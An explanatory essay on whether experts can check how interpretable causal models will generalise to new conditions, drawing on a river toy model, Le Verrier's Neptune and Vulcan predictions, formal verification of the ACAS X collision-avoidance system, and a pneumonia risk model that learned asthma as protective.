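# Can experts verify how an interpretable causal model will generalise to new conditions?

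## What it means to check a model beyond its data

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world that people use to predict what will happen and to choose what to do about it. Nearly every model gets some of its numbers from data on particular patients, years or roads, for example, and people eventually use the model under other conditions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced a model's data and the conditions in which people use it. The term "out-of-distribution" describes those new conditions.

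An *interpretable model* has parts and workings that a competent person can read and follow, unlike a black box. A *causal model* describes which variables affect which, and how, so it can be used to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them from outside. If a model is both, it seems that an expert such as an engineer, doctor or economist can think through conditions that its data don't cover and judge beforehand whether it will hold there, which nobody can do with a black box. Whether experts really can do this depends on what they check and what they check it against.

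### A river, its rain and its gauge

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work with a toy model of three variables, in which X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂. To make it concrete, let X₁ be the rain that falls upstream, Y the level of a river and X₂ the reading on a gauge in the water, each one measured as a departure from its usual value:

- X₁ = random variation with variance σ²
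- Y = X₁ + random variation with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + random variation with variance 1

Each line is a *mechanism*, the rule by which one variable depends on its direct causes. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so overrides its mechanism. Bending the gauge's needle changes X₂ but not the river, whereas seeding the clouds changes the rain and so raises the river. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

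A mechanism is *invariant* if it stays the same when other conditions change. For example, bending the needle does not change how rain affects the river. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms. If this is right, an expert facing new conditions has the manageable task of going through the mechanisms and judging whether the change affects each one.

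A purely statistical model does not give an expert a list of things to check. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, it predicts accurately only while the experimental conditions stay fixed, whereas causal models can also make predictions under shifts and interventions. But they note that a computer can learn a statistical model from passive observations, while a set of physical equations usually needs "an intelligent human to come up with it".

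### What a proof proves

Checking a model can mean verifying it or validating it. *Verification* establishes that a model or system has a certain property, while *validation* gathers evidence that the model matches the world closely enough. The strictest form of verification, *formal verification*, is a mathematical proof that requires a description of the system, a description of its environment, and a precise statement of the property.

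The river example illustrates all three. The system is a forecasting rule, "predict that the river level equals the rain". The environment is the second equation with σ² at most 20, together with any rain and any gauge reading. The property is that the forecast's average squared error is at most 20. The proof is that the forecast misses the river level by exactly the random variation in the second equation, which has variance at most 20.

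This proof is valid, even for gauges that jam, freeze or float away. Letting the gauge do anything is a *sound over-approximation*, a deliberately loose model that allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more. This looseness is an easy way to guard against unexpected behaviour, but it has a limit. If a model of traffic lets the other cars do anything, some crash is always possible and no useful property can be proved.

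However, the proof does not show that real rain raises the real river as the second equation describes. It shows only that the conclusion follows from the three inputs. If there is a dam upstream, the theorem is still true and the town may still flood. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept the same restriction for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where a guarantee holds only relative to a *world model* (a mathematical description of how actions change the environment) and a *safety specification* (a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable). Somebody still has to judge the inputs, and people expect the expert to do that.

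### Four conditions

Spelled out, the case for expert checking is an inference:

1. The expert can read the model.
2. Its mechanisms are right.
3. They stay the same in the new conditions.
4. The model leaves out nothing that matters.
5. So the model will hold in the new conditions, and the expert can know this beforehand.

An interpretable model meets the readability condition by construction, but this is easy to overrate. A wrong equation, such as "the river rises by twice the rain", is as readable as the correct one. Reading the model lets the expert compare its mechanism with what she knows, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

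The other three can each fail alone. The mechanism is wrong if the true factor is two. It is right but not invariant if the town paves the valley next year and the water runs off faster. The model is incomplete if an operator opens a sluice whenever he likes. The distinction between the last two failures is partly a choice of description, since one could equally say that the model lacked a variable for paving. In practice, checking invariance requires the expert to examine a part that is in the model, while checking completeness requires the expert to think of one that is missing.

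The conclusion contains two claims, that the model will hold under new conditions and that the expert can know it will. A model may meet all the requirements for generalising by luck, without anyone having grounds to say so. It may also predict well for a while with false mechanisms, in which case the expert who approved it was right for a bad reason.

### Why held-out data cannot settle it

Analysts usually test a model without an expert, by fitting it to part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. This is a good test of whether the model has learned the pattern or merely memorised the examples. Here are the results for three rules that predict the river's level. The weights come from the formulas of Arjovsky and colleagues, and the errors follow from the same three equations.

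| Predict the river from | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Average squared error on held-out data, σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gauge alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Rain and gauge | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 |

Held-out data favour the rule that leans on the gauge, by a factor of eleven. Now let the gauge stick at its usual reading. The error of the combined rule jumps from 0.91 to about 18, while the rule that uses rain alone keeps its error of 10. If the gauge sticks at a million, the combined rule forecasts a level of about 909,000. No quantity of held-out data from the period before the gauge stuck would have given warning, because every row of it came from a working gauge. (It should be said that the causal rule is much the worse one on every day when the gauge works. Its merit is that its error stays bounded when the gauge fails.)

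The two middle columns show a partial remedy. The weight on rain alone is 1 in both environments, while the other weights change, so someone who keeps data from different conditions apart can see which relations are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that the standard practice of shuffling all the data together before splitting it destroys this information. Training for the worst of the known environments does not help either. The same paper shows that, under mild technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the same errors, so the model still relies on the gauge. Comparing environments also covers only those that have been sampled, so a weight that is the same in two valleys may differ in a third.

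Completeness is even harder to check. If no operator opened the sluice while the data were being collected, the test error is the same whether or not a dam exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose million safe miles stop being good evidence if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Causality researchers use the transport formula to carry a result from one setting to another, but it requires a list of the mechanisms that differ. So experts have to judge invariance and completeness from their knowledge of the world, and how well they can do this depends on how good that knowledge is in their field.

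### Circuits and wards

In digital electronics, experts can check a model beyond its data very well. Engineers agree on the variables, which are the voltages on particular wires, and on the laws, which are given by a table of each gate's outputs. They also agree on where the laws stop, because the manufacturer publishes the temperatures, supply voltages and clock speeds within which the table holds. To judge whether a chip will work in a desert, an expert can look up its maximum rated temperature.

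A hospital ward has no data sheet that specifies how it behaves and under what conditions. Doctors can measure blood pressure, but frailty, the experience of the night staff and the habits of whoever types in the diagnosis also affect what happens to patients, and there is no agreed list of such factors. There is also no law for how a person with three illnesses responds to a fourth drug, and no stated range of conditions within which last year's relations still hold. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a system for detecting diabetic eye disease whose accuracy in Thai clinics suffered from socio-economic factors, which a retina specialist would have no particular reason to include in a model.

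A *poorly formalised domain* is a field whose relevant variables, laws and limits of validity have not been precisely stated and agreed, so nobody can prove or tightly bound how well a model matches the world. Fields can be poorly formalised to different degrees. A field can have agreed variables and an excellent law but still lack agreed limits of validity, and nineteenth-century astronomy is the best-known example.

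### Neptune

Newton's law of gravitation, applied to the Sun and planets, was a *theory-driven* or *structural* model, meaning that its form came from theory and astronomers fitted its free parameters, the masses and orbits, to observations. Any trained astronomer could understand it. But by the 1820s, astronomers could find no single orbit for Uranus that fit both the positions recorded since William Herschel discovered it in 1781 and seventeen earlier ones, recorded by observers who had mistaken it for a star.

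*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists possible explanations for why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The old observations were bad, a comet had struck Uranus, it had a massive moon, some medium slowed it down, an unknown planet was pulling at it, or gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. In most of these explanations the model left something out, and only in the last is its mechanism wrong.

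In June 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wrote that changing the law of gravitation to explain the errors in Uranus's predicted position should be a last resort, permissible only after every other cause had failed, because closer study had always disposed of such proposals before (quoted in Laskar, 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*). This was a sensible rule of thumb. Le Verrier eliminated the other candidates, assumed an unknown planet at about twice Uranus's distance from the Sun, and worked back from the errors to the body that would produce them. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter in which Le Verrier told him where to look. Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet that night, within one degree of the predicted position.

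The discovery of Neptune strongly confirmed that the model was incomplete, but Le Verrier was wrong about the planet's orbit and mass. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36.15 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), with limits of 35.04 and 37.90. The true figure is 30.11. He also predicted that the planet would take 217 years to orbit the Sun, when it takes 165, and gave it about twice its actual mass. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident".

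In 1848, Le Verrier defended his prediction of Neptune by arguing that a planet assumed to be too far away and too heavy would pull on Uranus much as the real one does, whereas nothing could have compensated for a wrong direction. He added that Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably only between 1812 and 1842, and that to ask him for its position long afterwards was to ask for a miracle. This is a fair account of where his method worked, but he gave it two years after the discovery, and the limits he had published beforehand were wrong. One likely reason is that he took his starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that has no mechanism behind it and that Neptune does not follow.

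### Vulcan

Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he compared his theory with twenty-one timed passages of Mercury across the face of the Sun, from 1697 to 1848, and found that the predicted motion was too small. Adding 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) made nearly everything fit to within a second. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives an observed total of 5,599.7 arcseconds a century, of which 5,025.6 come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 532 from the planets and the Sun's shape, leaving 42.6, give or take one.

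Le Verrier faced the same kind of discrepancy as before, in the same model, with his own recent success as a precedent. He first tried making Venus a tenth heavier, but rejected the idea because it would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than observations allowed. He concluded that something unseen lay inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor named Lescarbault reported a dark body crossing the Sun, Le Verrier questioned him in person, was convinced, and spent years looking for the planet Vulcan, which did not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity, a new theory of gravitation, gave 43 arcseconds without adding anything to the solar system.

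An expert could have known a good deal beforehand. To account for Mercury's motion, Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have noticed it as early as antiquity, according to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022). Le Verrier found it odd that nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun, so he also considered a swarm of small bodies. The readable model helped because astronomers could work out what a proposed repair implied elsewhere. This gave them grounds to reject a heavier Venus, as well as Asaph Hall's proposal to change the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. Berche and Medina report that Hall's change accounted for Mercury's motion but gave wrong predictions for the other planets. Each planet served as a separate environment, much like the two values of σ² on the river.

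In 1859, nobody could have known where Newton's law stopped being accurate, and the law itself gave no range. General relativity later showed that a planet's perihelion advances by an extra 6πGM/(c²p) per revolution, where G is Newton's constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light and p a measure of the size of the orbit. This is about a tenth of an arcsecond for Mercury and less for larger orbits. An astronomer with this formula could have said in advance how far to trust Newton's law for any planet, but the formula comes from the theory that replaced it.

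Le Verrier could therefore tell that one of the conditions had failed for Mercury, and by how much, but not which one, and the rule that had worked for Uranus misled him. MacTutor's *Le Verrier* quotes his aim in 1847, which was to put everything in harmony or else "to declare with certainty that there exist still unknown causes". He did the second superbly in Mercury's case.

The failure was also tiny, since forty-three arcseconds is less than a ten-millionth of the angle that Mercury covers in a century. An expert who had vouched for Newton's law at Mercury's distance would have been right for almost any practical purpose. Astronomers noticed the discrepancy only because they could explain nearly everything else about Mercury's motion. On a hospital ward, a missing cause with a relative effect many thousands of times larger could be mistaken for ordinary variation between patients.

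## Aircraft collision avoidance: a proof over a model of flight

Engineers who work on mid-air collisions have an easier subject than Le Verrier had. An encounter between two aircraft lasts about a minute and involves few quantities, and the laws of motion stay accurate far beyond the speeds and accelerations an airliner can reach. If experts can verify how a model will generalise beyond its data in any field other than digital electronics, they should be able to do it here.

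After a series of mid-air collisions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, decided in the 1970s to develop an onboard device called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). All large passenger aircraft must now carry it. When another aircraft (the *intruder*) comes dangerously close, the pilot of the equipped aircraft (the *ownship*) gets an *advisory*, an instruction about vertical speed such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The FAA later started work on a successor, ACAS X, which gives the same kind of advisories.

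The designers of TCAS worked out its advice from the geometry of flight paths, whereas the designers of ACAS X used optimisation. They described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot, and a computer then calculated a table of scores for every possible advisory in a great many situations. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table, interpolates between the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the best score. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) studies the 2014 version, whose table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions. The table as a whole is a black box, although every number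 in it can be inspected.

Even so, the problem suits formal methods. Seven quantities describe a situation in the table: the distance between the aircraft, their difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each, the size and angle of their relative horizontal velocity, and the previous advisory. The dynamics are school physics. The property to be proved is easy to state, because aviation engineers define a *near mid-air collision* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The forbidden zone is shaped like a hockey puck with the ownship at its centre.

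### A small model beside a large table

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table indirectly. They wrote their own model of an encounter, independent of the one the designers had used to compute the table. For each advisory, they worked out the *safe region*, the set of situations in which following that advisory prevents a near collision, and compared it with what the table recommends. An expert therefore has to judge only this small model, which she can read.

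The model makes these assumptions:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, both horizontally and vertically.
- The ownship also flies straight horizontally, but its vertical speed can change.
- The pilot begins to obey an advisory within five seconds and then accelerates towards the required vertical speed at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, the figures are three seconds and g/3.
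- Until she begins to obey, the pilot may accelerate up or down as she likes, within a limit.

The last assumption is a sound over-approximation of how pilots behave in those seconds. The team also proved that, because both aircraft fly straight, any three-dimensional encounter reduces to a head-on one in a vertical plane.

If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), a pilot who obeys it flies lowest by accelerating at exactly g/4 until she reaches that speed and then holding it. Every other way of obeying takes her higher, so an intruder is safe if it always stays below, or to one side of, the puck that travels along this lowest path.

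Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, head-on. According to the formulas, a pilot who reacts at once is climbing at 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, when she has gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if at least 5.6 seconds remain before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. If she takes five seconds to react and flies level meanwhile, the time needed is 10.6 seconds. If she may accelerate at up to g/3 in either direction during the delay, the worst case is that she starts to dive, and the time needed is almost 30 seconds. Only the assumption about the pilot differs between the three cases.

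The proof covers a whole encounter, in which the system may change its advice many times. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) condenses the theorem to one line, here with L for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

The part before the arrow is the starting condition: a few constants have sensible signs and the intruder is in the safe region. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means that the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or does nothing (*skip*), the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. *Nocol* means that there is no near collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved the statement by showing that L still holds after each round if it held before, and that L rules out a near collision. They used KeYmaera, a theorem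 prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

They stated the safe region in two ways and proved them equivalent. The first refers to all future moments, which is convenient for the proof. The second is a set of inequalities about the present situation only, so a computer can check a table entry with a little arithmetic instead of simulating every future flight path.

### What the comparison found

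The first comparison covered 4,461,600 head-on situations, using the safe region for a pilot who reacts immediately. In 44,306 of them (1.0% by these counts, though the paper reports 1.2%), the table's advisory fell outside its safe region. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then checked a newer version at all of the about 648.6 billion points in its table. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. Counterexamples made up 2.3% of the points if the pilot takes three seconds to react and 2.4% if she reacts at once.

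In one counterexample the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. The aircraft approach each other horizontally at 180 feet per second, so they pass in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot changes anything, they cross altitudes after 12 seconds and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately levels off after gaining 155 feet, and the intruder is within 67 feet of her altitude when they pass. The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

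This is a good result for expert checking. Nobody could read the designers' table, but comparing it with a readable model pointed them to particular faults. The billions of counterexamples are not necessarily dangerous, because the proof shows only that situations inside the safe region are safe. ACAS X also deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the safe region requires an advisory to work even if the pilot follows it forever.

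Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore added a weaker condition, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later correction can still prevent a near collision. The strict condition gave about 15 billion counterexamples among the roughly 196 billion points where no earlier advisory was in force, or about 8%. The weaker condition gave between 32 million and 899 million over the whole table, depending on how the pilot behaves. The team turned these counterexamples, which deserve an engineer's attention, into test cases for the designers. The ACAS X developers had already found at least one of the published faults by simulation, without formal methods.

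The theorem is also only about the safe regions, so it covers less than the title of a paper on "formal verification of ACAS X" suggests. The comparison with the real table took about eight days on 480 processor cores, but Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the table's points and they had no guarantee for the values in between. With interpolation, an advisory can be the best one in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner.

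### Which assumptions an expert has to accept

The laws of motion relate an aircraft's position to its acceleration in any weather and any year, so an expert only has to judge whether the model leaves something out. The model assumes that the positions of both aircraft are known perfectly and that the intruder does not turn, change its vertical speed or carry its own collision avoidance system. The comparison also ignores the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

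Jeannin and colleagues list these limits, and defend assuming straight paths on the ground that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is surely true of aircraft in general, but a collision avoidance system has to work in the rare encounters where something has already gone wrong, and turns may be more common in those. Platzer, a co-author of the earlier proofs, later described the limits more bluntly with Cleaveland and Mitsch. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the three write that earlier analyses of both TCAS and ACAS X assumed "severe restrictions" on the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits their guarantees in the real world.

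### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft, and it can also advise turns. One early prototype was a family of 45 neural networks, each with eight layers and 300 nodes. Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A ReLU node is therefore in one of two cases, on or off. Fixing the case for every node makes the whole network a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether any input violates a given property. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method so that it can leave the cases open. The algorithm searches for an input that violates the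 property, temporarily allows broken ReLU rules, repairs them one by one, and splits a node into its two cases only when necessary. If the search ends without finding such an input, the property is proved. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of these kinds for the prototype:

- The network always answers "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away.
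- It never answers "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course.
- For certain inputs, small changes to the input do not change the advice.

They also write that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to humans. So people can prove something about a model without being able to read it, as long as they can read the property. This weakens the idea that checking depends on interpretability, at least for properties that can be written in a line.

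These properties are modest, however. The second guarantees that the network will issue some advice when a collision threatens, but it would hold even if that advice were to turn in the wrong direction. None of the three kinds of property covers time, the movement of the aircraft or later decisions. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that researchers have verified for ACAS Xu, but still list the cumulative effect of multiple decisions as a challenge. Showing that the advice avoids collisions again requires a model of flight, with all its assumptions.

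Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers now compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute bounds on a network's outputs, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It can handle transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, now alongside image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights.

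However, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Their typical example of a task is to show that a classifier's answer stays the same when one particular image changes by less than some threshold. The result covers only inputs close to that image, and a photograph from a new camera may not be close to any image that anyone has checked. A tool that is a thousand times faster has the same limit, because people have no formula that defines "a photograph of a pedestrian" and so can't state the property for all such photographs.

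### Crews who do something else

The proof for ACAS X assumes, in the step called *motion*, that the pilot obeys the system. After the delay, the model includes only flights in which the pilot has reached the required vertical speed or is accelerating towards it. A flight in which the crew does something else is outside the model, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, Germany. Both had TCAS. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and moments later their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. They followed the controller and descended, while the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory, which was also to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

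The advisories were compatible, and the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed them. The accident does not refute the theorem, because it happened thirteen years before the proof and involved a different system. But it is a clear example of a cause missing from a model. A model with two aircraft and a pilot who obeys within five seconds does not include a controller, so its equations could all be correct even when a controller decides the outcome.

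The proof has to assume something about how the pilot responds, because no advisory is safe if the pilot may do anything. Jeannin and colleagues varied this assumption by repeating their 2016 comparison for sixteen combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Under the strict condition, the number of points at which no advisory could be proved safe rose from 10.4 billion for an immediate reaction to 13.5 billion for the slowest and most erratic pilot. This helps show how much the result depends on values that nobody knows exactly. The comparison covers a pilot who reacts slowly or erratically, but not one who is obeying someone else.

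An expert could have foreseen the conflict at Überlingen, since everyone in aviation knew that crews take orders from controllers. But she would have needed to think about authority and habit, which equations of motion don't describe. Anyone who hopes to extend such proofs to general AI systems will have to account for human behaviour in nearly every part of the model.

### Bugs around verified programs

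Proofs about pure software have this problem too, even though a program has no crew. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and that their developers had formally verified. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that were the main subject of the proofs, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems of this type, so the proofs had worked. The bugs were in parts that had been assumed correct. Many were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools.

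The neural network competition had a similar weakness until recently. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones. To allow for this, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The specification language was also loosely defined, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted.

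In 2026 the organisers introduced a version of the language with a formal grammar and began to require that a counterexample's input meet the specification exactly. They recompute the network's output in one fixed software environment, which they concede makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software. A proof about a network in exact arithmetic applies to a mathematical function, so whoever installs the network in an aircraft still has to show that the onboard computer calculates that function closely enough.

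## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

The engineers who checked ACAS X could compare it with equations of motion. Doctors checking a model that predicts which patients will die of pneumonia have no such equations, so they have to compare it with what they know about patients, an approach that worked in the best-known case.

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tried out machine learning on pneumonia. The aim was to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. This would save money, and it is also safer for low-risk patients, because a hospital is a dangerous place for anyone with a weak immune system. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature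 a single weight. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The networks were the obvious candidates for a clinical trial. But another method in the project produced rules in plain words, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Any doctor would expect the opposite. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team reasoned the networks must have learned the same pattern from the same patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they could not tell what else in it needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and do well, and a network trained on their results could then recommend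 sending them home. So the project went ahead with logistic regression, where changing one weight could fix the asthma problem.

### How to read one curve

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible model that people can still read. The data cover 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each patient has 46 features, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The team fitted the model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

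They used a *generalised additive model*, which computes a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up. Their version also includes scores for some pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map for a pair of features. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The fitted model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of ten pairs. A computer selected those ten from the 1,035 possible pairs.

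For example, the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. The model adds these scores to −2.197, the log odds for an average risk of 10%. If a patient's other scores are all zero, the total is −2.467 at age 40, a risk of 7.8%, and −1.847 at age 86, a risk of 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which multiplies the odds of dying by at least 2.7. A doctor can go through every term in this way, and nothing else contributes to the prediction.

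Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The table gives the AUC for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
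| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model is interpretable but not causal, and Caruana and colleagues warn readers that its curves are based on correlations.

### Why asthma looked protective

The additive model also gave asthma a negative score. The pattern was real. Doctors worried so much about pneumonia patients with asthma that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this care was effective enough that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall.

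Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and would kill 20% of asthma patients under the same care, but doctors put all the asthma patients in intensive care, where 6% die. The data contain only the 6% death rate for asthma patients, so a model fitted to them gives asthma a score of about −0.55 relative to other patients. But someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know her risk if she is *not* admitted, for which the right score is +0.81. If the hospital follows the model and sends asthma patients home, 20% of them die instead of 6%. *Interpretable machine learning*, a 2019 review of definitions and methods, describes the same harm, in which asthma patients would have had a lower priority for a hospital bed if nobody had read the model.

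In terms of the four conditions, the model leaves out treatment. The link between asthma and survival holds only while doctors keep treating asthma patients as they did when the data were collected, and using the model as intended would change that treatment.

As with the river gauge, testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem. The 4,352 test patients received the same kind of care as the other patients, so a model with the medically correct score would do worse on them. Reading one rule was enough to reveal the problem, although the rule came from a different model than the one the project wanted to use. This rule learner was less accurate than the neural networks, but it had been fitted to similar patients, so the team could see that the networks could have the same problem. A readable model can therefore be useful for inspecting data, even if nobody ever uses it to make predictions.

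The curves showed other features of the data that would matter in a new hospital. Heart rate is coded as zero for 91% of the patients, meaning that it was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. There is no data to support the model's curve over that range, which is where most patients would fall in a hospital whose monitors record every heart rate. The model also assigns a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital cut back on tests to save money, the model would assign that lower risk to sicker patients too. An expert who reads these curves can foresee both problems, provided she knows how hospitals record data.

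### Errors that agree with what doctors expect

The asthma score in the real model stood out only because intensive care worked so well that the score contradicted what every doctor knew. If we change one of the invented figures so that intensive care reduces the death rate of asthma patients to 11% instead of 6%, the model gives asthma a score of +0.11. This has the right sign but is still far below the correct +0.81, so the hospital would still send home patients who should be admitted. A doctor who read the score would probably accept it.

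The same could be true of any condition that makes doctors take extra care. Cancer raises the predicted risk considerably, and Caruana and colleagues give sensible reasons for this, such as drugs that suppress the immune system. But if cancer patients also received more attentive care, the score would understate their risk at home without looking odd.

Even an effect with the wrong sign can go unnoticed. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, but report that researchers on the 1990s project noticed neither problem. They would remove these terms only if further investigation confirmed the suspicion.

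The age curve is a harder case, with slight jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement, since many people in the 1990s retired at about 65, which might have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they sought care. They suggest that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact. These explanations are reasonable, but a knowledgeable reader can think of a reasonable explanation for almost any bump. Caruana and colleagues also list overfitting, correlation or interaction with other variables (measured or not), and a real effect as possible causes, and admit that they cannot say which is right.

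In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) argue that people may find explanations extracted from trained networks easier to understand when they match expectations, which leads to a preference for explanations that confirm prior beliefs. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it fits the pneumonia case. Experts who check a model against their knowledge will find where the two disagree, and some of these disagreements will be discoveries rather than errors in the model. They will not find mistakes that they share with the model.

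### The same accuracy with different curves

Different curves may also fit the data about equally well. Suppose that two features almost always occur together, such as having asthma and carrying an inhaler. An additive model can put a score of −0.5 on asthma and 0 on the inhaler, or 0 on asthma and −0.5 on the inhaler, or +0.5 on asthma and −1 on the inhaler. All three versions make the same predictions for nearly every patient in the data, so their test accuracy is nearly the same, but their predictions differ for an asthma patient who has left her inhaler at home. A doctor would reject the first version and might approve the third.

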